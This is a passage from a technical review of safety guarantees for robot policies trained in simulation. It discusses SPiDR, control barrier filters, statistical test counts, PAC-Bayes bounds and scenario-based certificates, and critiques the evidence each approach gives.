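The safety claim therefore depends mainly on the closeness assumption, which simulation alone can't test. If the assumption holds and λ is large enough, SPiDR bounds the expected discounted cost in one real environment, but not the probability that a run contains a violation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) objects that the guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to a particular trained policy in its actual environment. Certifying such a policy requires a separate test.

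The theory also fits real robots only loosely. Its constants depend on the number of possible states. With eight simulators and only 100 states, the terms that should shrink as n grows are still larger than the greatest distance between any two states, so the bound gives no information. A finite L also requires the expected remaining cost to change smoothly with the state. In the quadruped experiment below, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold, so the expected remaining cost will generally jump there too. The theorem gives a reason to penalise disagreement, but only experiments can show whether SPiDR works on robots.

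### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and the cost of hitting an obstacle increased with speed. A Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow velocity commands, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. They ran five trials with the car and ten with the quadruped.

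Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation on both tasks but far exceeded it on the real machines. SPiDR met the limit on both machines. On the quadruped, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward moving from simulation to reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the other policy often drove too fast and overshot the goal. Caution therefore sacrificed little reward here, but on the car excess speed reduced both reward and safety, which will not be true of every task.

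The comparison also included RAMU, from *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies risk measures to uncertainty about the dynamics. With RAMU, the quadruped followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. But RAMU was trained in a single nominal simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues acknowledge that it might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

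SPiDR's tuning did use some information from the real robots. As and colleagues recommend choosing a range for λ in simulation, starting on the robot with the largest value, and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But each reduction in λ removes some of the margin that the theorem relies on. The evidence that the final policy is safe is the cost measured over a handful of trials on one robot.

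In simulation, As and colleagues covered more environments, using six tasks in which the test simulator deliberately differed from the training simulator. In most tasks, they changed a parameter that training had held fixed, such as pole length or robot mass. For the race car, they trained with a simple model of the car's motion and tested with one that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. SPiDR kept the measured cost within the limit on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four locomotion and cart-pole tasks, but only SPiDR met the limit on the race car.

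Two simpler remedies failed on the race car. Widening the randomised throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomisation safe in simulation, probably because no throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces. Training with a lower cost limit reduced the cost on the real car, but the car still exceeded its limit even when the training limit was zero, because the algorithm failed to find a policy with zero cost. A lower limit also applies the same caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR applies the most caution where the simulators disagree.

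The penalty was large enough to cover the difference between training and test costs in all six tasks that As and colleagues checked, but the margin was close to zero in the simulated humanoid task. In three tasks where they varied the number of simulators, eight or more were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 added little training time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses SPiDR policies as a cautious starting point for further learning in the target environment, and reports no constraint violations during learning in its simulated tests.

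### Filtering actions only during training

SPiDR makes risky actions expensive in training but still lets the simulated robot take them. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead correct unsafe actions before the simulated robot executes them. They do this with a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside a safe set of states and zero on its boundary. For obstacle avoidance, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. A safe action must satisfy

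rate of change of h ≥ −k h

for some positive constant k. With k = 1.5 per second, the robot may approach an obstacle at 3 m/s from 2 m away, but at only 0.15 m/s from 10 cm away. If it always obeys this rule, h cannot become negative.

During training, a filter checks each action that the policy proposes against this rule and replaces any action that breaks it with the closest one that satisfies it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as a projection. CBF-RL also subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy proposes an unsafe action, and the penalty grows with the size of the correction. This encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself, and the engineers remove the filter before deployment. Yang and colleagues justify removing it by pointing to a humanoid's limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state.

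For a single barrier constraint, a short formula gives the corrected action, so filtering adds little to training time. CBF-RL used only one constraint at a time for this reason, according to *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025), which presents a faster computation that makes training with several constraints practical.

Yang and colleagues measured what each part contributes in a two-dimensional navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

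| Used in training | With filter at deployment | Without filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Without the filter, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one with no safety training, presumably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Adding the penalty to training largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The resulting success rate of 92.7% is within sampling error of the 91.9% for a policy trained with the penalty alone, so this test does not show that adding the filter to training helps if the robot deploys without it. The advantage of training with both was clearer under random disturbances to the motion, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

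The policy, trained under domain randomisation, steered a Unitree G1 humanoid around obstacles even when the velocity command would have led to a collision. The robot also climbed concrete stairs outdoors and wooden stairs with 14 cm steps, which none of its sensors could detect. On 30 cm steps, the robot climbed up and down with the CBF-RL policy but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy that lacked the barrier terms. Yang and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations and give no trial counts or failure rates.

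Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, use the same approach to help a humanoid keep its balance under heavy loads. In simulation, adding the barrier function improved their combined balance measure by 35.7%. They apply the barrier to a teacher policy, then train a second policy to imitate both this teacher and another one, so the policy on the robot never trains with the filter. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) instead keeps the filter at deployment and adapts the policy to it.

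The theorem in *CBF-RL* covers much less than the humanoid trials. It applies only to a point that moves at exactly the velocity a safe controller chooses. If the simulation's time steps are small, h can fall below zero only by a small amount, which vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem does not cover the learned policy after the filter is removed.

That last condition can fail when the robot cannot observe the floor's friction. At 3 m/s and 2 m from an obstacle, the rule with k = 1.5 requires the robot to decelerate at 4.5 m/s². A floor with μ = 0.8 allows this, but on a floor with μ = 0.2 the robot could not stop in time. Domain randomisation may teach the policy to slow down earlier, but Yang and colleagues do not prove that it will.

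## How many test environments does a safety claim need?

In SPiDR's hardware trials, a quadruped completed all ten runs without falling. A robot that falls in a quarter of its runs would still get through ten runs without falling about 6% of the time, so this result can't show that falls are rare. Elementary probability gives the number of tests needed to show that, provided that the engineers fix the policy before testing and draw the test environments independently from the same distribution as those the robot will meet.

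### Counting failures

Suppose engineers draw N environments, run the policy once in each, and record whether the run contains a violation. Let q be the probability of a violation in one run in one newly drawn environment, which is the mean of p(φ). The probability that all N runs are clean is (1 − q)^N. If q is above the risk level ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)^N. The engineers can therefore choose N so that

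(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

and certify the policy only if all N runs are clean. A policy with q above ε then has at most a probability δ of passing.

Solving for N gives ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. For δ = 5%, this is about 3/ε, or 299 environments for ε = 1% and 2,995 for ε = 0.1%. Raising confidence takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the risk level. At ε = 1%, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% cuts δ by a factor of 50 and increases the number of tests from 299 to 688. Cutting ε by the same factor, with confidence still at 95%, would require about 15,000 tests. The number of tests doesn't depend on the robot's complexity.

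If k of the N runs fail, the upper bound on q is the largest value q′ for which

P(at most k failures in N runs, given q′) = Σ C(N, i) q′^i (1 − q′)^(N−i) ≥ δ

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. One failure in 299 runs gives a bound of 1.58% instead of 1%.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many policies that meet the requirement. The table shows three tests that each certify ε = 1% with 95% confidence.

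| Failures allowed | Environments | Chance of passing if q = 0.1% | Chance of passing if q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 runs but would extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a policy with q = 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets two opportunities to pass.

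### What one run per environment can show

The probability of a clean test depends only on the mean of p(φ). In the earlier example with 100 floors, policy A always fails on one floor, and policy B fails in 1% of runs on every floor. Both therefore have a 5% chance of passing 299 tests on independently drawn floors. A certified mean of 1% is also consistent with a 10% failure probability in a tenth of environments.

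Repeated runs in the same environment cannot replace tests in new ones. If engineers draw only three floors and run policy A 100 times on each, they have a 97% chance of seeing no failures, because they will probably miss the bad floor. With 300 independently drawn floors, that chance falls to 5%.

To certify that p(φ) is below a tolerance α in most individual environments, the engineers need either more environments or several runs in each. Suppose p exceeds α in more than a share ε of environments. A randomly drawn environment then produces at least one violation in r runs with probability greater than ε(1 − (1 − α)^r). So M environments with r clean runs in each are enough if

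(1 − ε(1 − (1 − α)^r))^M ≤ δ

For α = ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the requirement is much larger than 299 runs.

| Runs in each environment | Environments | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 100 | 472 | 47,200 |
| 299 | 314 | 93,886 |

Testing each environment once requires the fewest runs overall, which suits a simulator that can change friction instantly. On real sites, where setting up a new environment may take a day, doing more runs at fewer sites would usually be faster. If the outcome hardly varies within an environment, p is close to 0 or 1, and the original 299 single runs are also enough to certify the share of bad environments.

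### Bounds on cost

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) collects bounds on the probability of failure and on three properties of a run's total cost: a chosen quantile, the expected value, and the mean over the worst share of runs. All four bounds require independent runs of a fixed policy but no knowledge of how costs are distributed. The runs can come from a physical robot or a simulator, but the basic bounds assume that a simulator reproduces the real randomness exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this is never quite true, and they derive other bounds that allow for a stated mismatch.

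Their failure bound is equivalent to the Clopper–Pearson bound above. Their quantile bound is one of the observed costs. With 299 runs, for example, the highest observed cost is at least the 99% quantile with 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for zero failures, since all 299 costs would fall below that quantile at most 5% of the time.

Expected cost is harder to bound because a rare run with an enormous cost may be missing from the sample. The bound therefore needs a known maximum cost. It averages the observed costs, but first replaces the lowest share g of them with this maximum, where

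g = √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

With 299 runs and δ = 5%, g is 7.1%. Suppose the cost is the number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run, and all 299 runs have a cost of zero. The direct bound on expected cost is then 71 unsafe steps per run, almost three times the customary limit of 25. The failure count gives a tighter bound from the same data. At most 1% of runs contain a violation, and no run can contain more than 1,000 unsafe steps, so the expected cost is at most 10. Certifying the limit of 25 from violation-free runs alone takes 2,397 runs with the direct bound and 119 with the failure count. The direct bound is more useful for a policy that incurs small costs in most runs, because its failure probability would be close to 100%.

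Bounding the mean cost over the worst runs takes even more data. For the worst 1% of runs at 95% confidence, it takes about 15,000 runs to get a bound below the known maximum cost.

Vincent and colleagues checked the four bounds in standard simulations of simple robots, where only the starting state was random. They computed each bound 1,000 times at 80% confidence, using 100 new runs each time, and compared the results with estimates from 10,000 runs. Each bound held at least 80% of the time. The bounds on the quantile and the failure probability were close to the true values, and the other two were looser. In another experiment, they judged 20 policies for a four-legged robot against a required success rate of 70%, using only ten runs per test. Policies below 70% passed less than 20% of the time, as the theory predicts. In both experiments, the runs used for the bounds and the runs used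 to check them came from the same simulator, so the experiments tested the mathematics under its own assumptions.

### Choosing the best of many policies

Engineers often test many policies and keep the best one. Suppose they test 100 candidates, each with q just above 1%. Each candidate has almost a 5% chance of completing 299 clean runs. If the results were independent, at least one candidate would pass with probability 99.4%, and the engineers would wrongly certify it.

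The union correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With δ/100 = 0.05%, each candidate needs 757 clean runs instead of 299, and the probability that any candidate with q above 1% passes is then at most 5%. This holds even if all candidates face the same environments, where a lucky draw may help many of them at once. If each candidate gets its own independent environments, the Šidák correction applies and 754 runs are enough. Engineers can instead choose a winner by any method and then test only that policy in 299 new environments. This needs no correction as long as they accept the result and don't move on to the runner-up if the winner fails.

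Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg. The egg's density varied randomly between runs from 700 to 1,200 kg/m³, and its sliding friction from 0.8 to 1.2. They ran each of 20 fixed sequences of movements 30 times and selected the one with the lowest bound on the 70% quantile of cost. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the selected sequence held less often than the promised 80%. The corrected bound, which lowers the permitted error for each sequence from 20% to about 1.1%, met the target.

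### Training until the policy passes

If a policy fails its test, engineers can use the failures to improve it. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) automate this in *SMC-ES* by combining training with statistical model checking, which runs a system in randomly sampled simulations until the results support a chosen bound. They set both ε and δ to 1%, which requires at least 459 runs without a failure. They also applied this check to 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking robots, and only 6 passed on safety. The 25 policies were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not enforce a limit on the probability of falling.

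Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, extend the method so that it also searches for the largest set of starting states from which a policy is safe. A scenario in their method is a starting state, drawn uniformly from the current region, together with a sequence of random disturbances. The loop works as follows:

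1. Start with a small region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under an approximate linear model of the robot.
2. Train a neural network on a finite set of scenarios. The training algorithm, an evolution strategy, makes random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best.
3. Record the lowest reward on the training scenarios, and set the required reward β slightly below it.
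4. Sample new scenarios and look for any in which the policy violates a constraint or earns less than β.
5. If there are such counterexamples, add them to the training scenarios and return to step 2.
6. If there are none, accept the policy, enlarge the region along one axis, and return to step 2. If no policy passes in the larger region, go back to the last accepted policy and stop enlarging along that axis.

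The loop ends when no axis can grow further. The resulting certificate covers safety and reward together:

P(total reward < β or at least one violation) ≤ ε

The probability is over new scenarios, and under the certificate the inequality holds with confidence 1 − δ. With ε = 1%, at least 99% of runs must be safe and earn a reward of at least β. In most constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward figure is an average, so a few runs may earn almost nothing.

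But the scenarios vary only the starting state and the disturbances, not hidden mass or friction, so the certificate applies to one simulated robot. In the experiments, the disturbances were random sensor and motor noise, and the more robust of the two versions trained with this noise. The same loop could draw a new φ for each scenario, and it would then certify an average over configurations.

### Does the certificate account for repeated checks?

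Curcio and colleagues restart verification from scratch after each failed check and state that the guarantee applies only to the policy that finally passes. Fresh scenarios prevent a policy from passing merely because it trained on the test, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass. If the loop tested 50 unsafe candidates and each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Neither paper describes adjusting δ for this. The proof in *SMC-ES* applies the single-check guarantee to the policy that the loop returns.

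The error may be small in practice. According to *SMC-ES*, a successful check requires well over 1,000 consecutive clean scenarios, more than twice the minimum of 459. A policy with a failure probability above 1% would have at most a 0.0043% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios. By the union bound, the loop could then make about 230 checks before the total probability of a false certificate reached 1%. To make the claim rigorous, the method would have to limit the number of checks or reduce δ with each one. For example, it could allow an error of δ/(i(i + 1)) on check i, since these errors sum to at most δ over any number of checks. The fiftieth check would then need 1,239 clean scenarios, which is feasible in simulation.

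### Larger regions and hardware tests

Curcio and colleagues applied their method to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor that flies to a target. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial region for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. These ratios compare regions with different guarantees. The linear controller is safe from every starting state in the initial region if the linear model is correct, while the learned policy may fail from 1% of the starting states in the final region.

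The factor of 224 is also less impressive than it seems. If both factors refer to volume, as the method's objective suggests, the region's axes grew by about 57% on average for both robots. The quadrotor's factor is larger because its state has twelve dimensions and the cart's has four. Since the original region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, a policy could fail everywhere in the original region and still meet the 1% limit in the enlarged one. Curcio and colleagues rule this out by reporting successful checks for both regions.

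Four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all trained with domain randomisation, failed the same checks. On the initial region, they violated safety in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios with the cart and 5.3% to 47.6% with the quadrotor. The certified policies needed up to 1,000 processor cores for 14 to 32 hours on the quadrotor task, whereas the other algorithms took about 10 hours on one desktop processor.

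The hardware tests compared the two learned policies with the linear controller, in still air and with a powerful fan blowing at the robot. In still air, the policy trained with noise brought the cart to rest within 58 to 85 control steps, or less than two seconds, while the linear controller took more than 950 steps. With the fan on, both learned policies completed the quadrotor's course between waypoints in an indoor cage, but the linear controller failed. These trials covered a few starting positions and one flight task, far too few to confirm a 1% failure probability on the real machines.

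Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the certified region to measure whether a policy is ready for deployment. Policies from the first round, certified only on the small region, did worse. One failed to stabilise the cart, and neither quadrotor policy completed the course in a more detailed simulator.

A later experiment shows that a large region isn't sufficient. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller networks with the same method. Some controlled the quadrotor directly, and others added a correction to the output of a fixed linear controller. In simulation, all ten quadrotor policies with the linear controller passed the check, compared with seven of ten for direct control, and they had larger certified regions on average. The team then flew the best certified policy of each design. The policy with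 the linear controller crashed at both control frequencies, 50 and 100 steps a second, while direct control completed the course. More simulated tests would not have revealed this problem, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the linear controller performing poorly when the real quadrotor differs from the model it is based on.

### Many simulations without a certificate

*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* does vary hidden mass and friction, but produces a weaker result. In it, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) simulated two robot arms passing a box from one to the other. They first simulated the whole task with the most likely mass and friction. Then they picked out the critical moments and re-simulated only a single time step at each one with many other values. They used two critical moments and 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.

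At each moment, Johansson and colleagues compute how close the grip is to slipping and how close the motors are to their torque limits, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the limit. The safety score is the larger of these values, averaged over the assumed distribution of mass and friction, and the robot may proceed if every score is below 0.75. The initial scores were 0.733 and 0.781, so the filter rejected the plan. They then narrowed the distribution artificially, as if the robot had tested the box with a careful movement. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the plan passed.

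A mean score of 0.367 shows only that at most 36.7% of the distribution is at a limit at that moment. It is not the probability that the plan fails. The box might be far from slipping under most values of mass and friction and certain to slip under the rest, or moderately close to slipping under all of them. A threshold of 0.75 would allow up to 75% of the distribution to be at a limit. The method also starts every re-simulation from the state that the most likely box would have reached, although a heavier box might have slipped earlier. Johansson and colleagues describe the accepted plan as guaranteed to be safe in their results, but write in their conclusion that the method gives no "absolute guarantees".

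Their 2,304 combinations aren't comparable to the 299 environments needed for a 1% claim, because each of the 299 tests is a complete run in a randomly drawn environment, with a recorded success or failure. Johansson and colleagues could make such a claim by simulating the whole handover with 299 random draws of mass and friction, though it would still depend on the simulator and the assumed distribution.

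### Failures per hour

Industrial safety standards use much lower risk levels than these experiments. Robot standards such as ISO 10218 refer to the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

A risk level of 1% per run is far from this, since it amounts to about 1.8 failed runs an hour for the 20-second runs considered earlier. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that λ is at most one per million hours, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 540 million runs. Running continuously, one robot would take 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 about four months. A single failure would raise the requirement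 to about 4.7 million hours.

However, the two kinds of figure measure different events. The standard's target covers dangerous faults in the equipment that performs safety functions, such as an emergency stop. A violation by a learned policy may not hurt anyone if a separate safety function stops the robot in time. Manufacturers also usually demonstrate level d by calculating it from component failure rates, the use of redundant channels, and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, rather than by running a machine for millions of hours. No comparable method exists for calculating a neural network's reliability from its parts.

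Simulation could supply the 3 million hours in about three days, using 4,096 simulated robots that each run ten times faster than real time. But the result would apply to the real robot only if the simulator accurately modelled events that happen once in a million hours and the environment distribution gave those events the right probability. One such event might be the combination of a worn tyre, a wet floor and an unusual load.

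## Can the training environments also supply the guarantee?

The tests in the previous section need environments that the policy has never trained on. When each environment is a scanned building or a real site, engineers would rather use all of them for both training and the guarantee. But results in the training environments are biased evidence, because training selects a policy for doing well in those environments.

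A policy selected for its results in the training environments looks better than it is, just as the best of many tested policies does. If 1,000 policies each have a true failure rate of 10% and their results are independent, there is an 86% chance that the best one fails in at most two of 100 environments. Training a neural network amounts to searching through far more than 1,000 policies. In the extreme case, a network could recognise each training room from its first camera image and replay a stored route. It would never collide in training, but we could not infer anything from that about how it would perform in other rooms.

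The union correction from the previous section handles a finite list of candidates, but a network with continuous weights allows infinitely many. PAC-Bayes bounds and scenario bounds can cover this case. PAC-Bayes bounds add a penalty for how far training moved the policy from a starting point fixed in advance. Scenario bounds depend on how many of the sampled environments determined the final policy.

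### PAC-Bayes control

In PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) control, engineers train a probability distribution P over policies, and the robot draws its policy from P. If the policy is a neural network, P can be a normal distribution for each weight, and training adjusts the means and variances. The engineers must also fix a prior distribution, P₀, over the same policies before looking at any training environment. P is called the posterior, although it need not follow from Bayes' rule.

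The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far training moved P from P₀:

D(P‖P₀) = Σ P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π))

If the prior has 50 equally likely policies, the divergence is 0 when P is uniform over all 50, 1.6 when P is uniform over ten of them, and 3.9 when P puts all its probability on one. For normal distributions, shifting the means of ten parameters by one prior standard deviation each gives a divergence of 5 if the variances stay the same.

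Majumdar and colleagues scale the cost of a run to lie between 0 and 1. If C_S(P) is the mean cost in N training environments, and C(P) the expected cost in new environments from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments,

C(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √((D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

For N = 1,000, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75 and the square root is 0.083. If the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate is the training rate plus 8.3 percentage points.

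This form is convenient for training but loose when failures are rare. For the final certificate, Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter bound, the largest collision rate q whose divergence from the training rate is at most (D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. With the same numbers, this lowers the bound from 13.3% to 9.5% for a training rate of 5%, and from 8.3% to 1.4% for a training rate of zero.

The bound holds for any prior chosen without looking at the training environments, though a poor prior makes it loose. Large networks are a problem because the divergence adds up over parameters. If training shifts a million weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each, the divergence is 5,000 and the square root exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

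The certificate's guarantee is an average over the policies in P as well as over environments. A bound of 10% allows a distribution in which one policy in ten always crashes and the others never do. If a manufacturer draws one policy from that distribution and installs it on every robot, there is a 10% chance that every robot crashes on every run. Drawing a new policy before each run would spread the failures across robots and runs. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical applications may need a single fixed policy, and they leave extending the method to such policies for future work.

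### What the bounds promised and what the robots did

In the simulated obstacle task introduced earlier, a ground robot drives at a fixed 2.5 m/s for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It senses distances along 20 rays and uses a simple rule to steer away from nearby obstacles. Majumdar and colleagues prepared 50 versions of this rule, used a uniform prior over them, and chose P to minimise the bound itself, not just the training cost. Because the list of policies is finite, convex optimisation can find the best P. The bound holds with 99% confidence.

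| Training environments | Proved bound on collision rate | Measured rate in 100,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Using a hundred times as many training environments nearly halved the bound the engineers could prove but hardly changed the robot's behaviour.

They also trained a more flexible steering rule with ten continuous parameters on 100 environments. Its measured collision rate was 7.5%, lower than with the 50 fixed rules, but its bound was higher, at 22.4%. Choosing between the two by their bounds would therefore have favored the less safe one. Because a collision count doesn't change smoothly with the parameters, they used the distance to the nearest obstacle as a substitute during training, but they still computed the final bound from actual collisions.

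The neural-network test used a simulated arm that grasps objects seen by a depth camera. The network's image-processing layers came from a network trained on photographs and stayed fixed, so P covered only the last three layers. After training on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An ordinary network with the same architecture, trained only to minimise the training cost, grasped 78.0%. The penalty on divergence may therefore have improved the policy as well as certifying it, though the comparison involves only one network of each kind.

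The hardware test used a small drone flying at 2 m/s in a netted area. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, but the proof covers only simulated environments. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. This is consistent with the guarantee but only weak evidence for it, since two failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The drone had no onboard obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked it and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

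### Adding a backup policy

Better mathematics can only bring the bound closer to the true failure rate. To lower the failure rate itself, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues) combines PAC-Bayes control with a backup policy for indoor navigation from camera images. A performance policy steers the robot toward the goal. Before the robot takes each action this policy proposes, a learned function predicts how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. If the predicted distance is too small, the backup policy takes over.

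Training has two stages, which supply the prior and the posterior:

1. In the "Sim" stage, the robot trains in rooms with randomised obstacles or furniture. The policy receives a short list of random numbers, 20 by default in the simpler rooms, and the training rewards it for taking recognisably different routes for different numbers. The distribution of these numbers is the prior.
2. In the "Lab" stage, the network weights stay fixed. The robot trains in a new set of rooms drawn from the distribution it will meet in deployment, and only the distribution of the random numbers changes.

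This division avoids the problem with large networks. The first stage can change the weights as much as needed without adding to the divergence, because it does not use the Lab rooms. The second stage changes only the means and variances of a few numbers.

A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision, so one bound on the success rate covers both task and safety. The bound holds whether or not the backup policy works. If the policy steers the robot into a wall in some Lab rooms, those collisions lower the training success rate and therefore the guaranteed success rate.

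Hsu and colleagues report that, in realistic room layouts, shielding raised the guaranteed rate of safe task completion from 36.6% to 78.6%, and the guaranteed rate of collision-free runs from 36.7% to 79.4%. They also give 78.6% as the average *measured* success rate in the same setting, but they say that measured success exceeded the guarantee in every setting. One of the two uses of 78.6% therefore seems to be an error, and the actual guarantee may be lower. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the gain from shielding as about 40%.

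The results depended on how early the backup policy intervened. In the realistic rooms, the average success rate was 67.8% with the smallest safety margin tested, 78.6% with the middle one and 76.2% with the largest. In one run with the largest margin, the backup policy steered the robot away from the target and towards a wall, where it got stuck. Depending on the setting, the method reduced safety violations by 4% to 77% during Lab training and by 26% to 54% in later tests, compared with earlier methods that learn only from actual collisions.

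Hsu and colleagues then ran the policies on a quadruped in real indoor spaces. They report that their method was safer and more successful than the alternatives, and that the results agreed with the guarantee. But the Lab rooms were also simulated, so the proof does not cover differences between simulated and real cameras or legs. The researchers estimate that a reasonably tight bound needs at least a few hundred Lab environments, and suggest that companies with enough resources could use real environments.

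### Counting the environments that determine the solution

The scenario approach can certify a single policy without a prior. In the braking example, suppose engineers measure friction on N randomly drawn floors and choose the highest speed that lets the robot stop within 2 m on all of them. The most slippery sampled floor determines this speed, so removing any other floor would not change it. A support sample is one whose removal changes the solution.

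The robot will overrun on a new floor only if that floor is more slippery than every sampled one. The share of such floors exceeds ε only if none of the N samples came from the most slippery share ε. The probability of that is (1 − ε)^N, as in a held-out test with no failures, so 299 floors are again enough for ε = 1% at 95% confidence. Here the engineers also used the floors to choose the speed, but reusing the data does not weaken the guarantee because they chose only one number and a single floor determined it.

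More complicated policies usually have more support samples. For a drone in a crosswind, a strong wind from the left may limit how close the drone can fly to obstacles on one side, and a strong wind from the right may limit it on the other. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, use the number of support samples to bound the risk. An uncertain parametric Markov decision process has a finite set of states and actions, and its transition probabilities depend on a configuration φ drawn from an unknown distribution. They sample N configurations, assume that the transition probabilities in each are known exactly, and look for the policy with the highest success probability in the worst sampled configuration. If that probability is λ, the certificate states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

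P(success probability in a new φ is below λ) ≤ ε

This is a share guarantee. If failing the task counts as a violation, the per-environment tolerance α is 1 − λ.

The engineers learn the bound ε only after solving the problem, when they can count the support samples. With the paper's settings of 200 sampled environments and 99.999% confidence, the theorem gives an ε of about 8.6% for one support sample, 18.7% for 12 and 24.5% for 20.

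Raskin and Sankur's result implies that finding the best policy exactly is computationally hard, so Rickard and colleagues improve a policy step by step. They start with random actions, find the sampled environment where the policy does worst, adjust the policy to do better there, and repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments. At the end, they treat the environments tied for worst as support samples.

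On a drone benchmark, the method took about a day. In the version with uniformly distributed wind conditions, the resulting policy had a success probability of at least 19.5% (λ) in every sampled wind. The certificate allowed the policy to fall below that level in up to 24.5% (ε) of new winds, and in tests it did so in 7.7%. With λ this low, the safety guarantee is weak however accurate ε is, because a policy that fails four times out of five would still meet it.

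The common simplification that gives every transition probability its own range was faster, but it guaranteed a success probability of only 6.5%. Its risk bound was 100% because so many samples determined an endpoint of some range. An earlier method by Badings and colleagues guaranteed 30.1% with a risk bound of 5.6%, but it computes a separate policy for each wind, so the robot must know φ. When Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one sampled wind and tested it in another, the policy fell short of 30.1% in about 75% of cases.

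The theorem also assumes that the policy is the unique optimum and that the support samples alone would produce the same solution. Rickard and colleagues show that their algorithm converges in experiments, but leave a full analysis to later work. If the algorithm stopped too early, the count of tied environments, and therefore the risk bound, could be too low.

### When the sampled environments are themselves unknown

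Engineers rarely know the exact transition probabilities of a sampled environment. Usually, they can only run the robot there and observe what happens. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore combine a bound over environments with a statistical estimate inside each one.

The method splits the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set, and derives the guarantee only from the verification set. In each verification environment, it counts how often an action in a given state led to each next state, and uses the counts to calculate an interval for every transition probability. The result is an interval Markov decision process. If an environment has 100 unknown transitions and the total permitted error is 0.01%, each interval may have a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true probability. Suppose a gust pushed the drone off course in 100 of 1,000 attempts. At that confidence,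 the interval runs from 6.2% to 15.7%. With 100,000 attempts and the same frequency, it narrows to about 9.5% to 10.5%.

Robust dynamic programming then finds a fixed policy's lowest success probability over all values within the intervals. With 99.99% confidence, the true success probability in that environment is at least this high.

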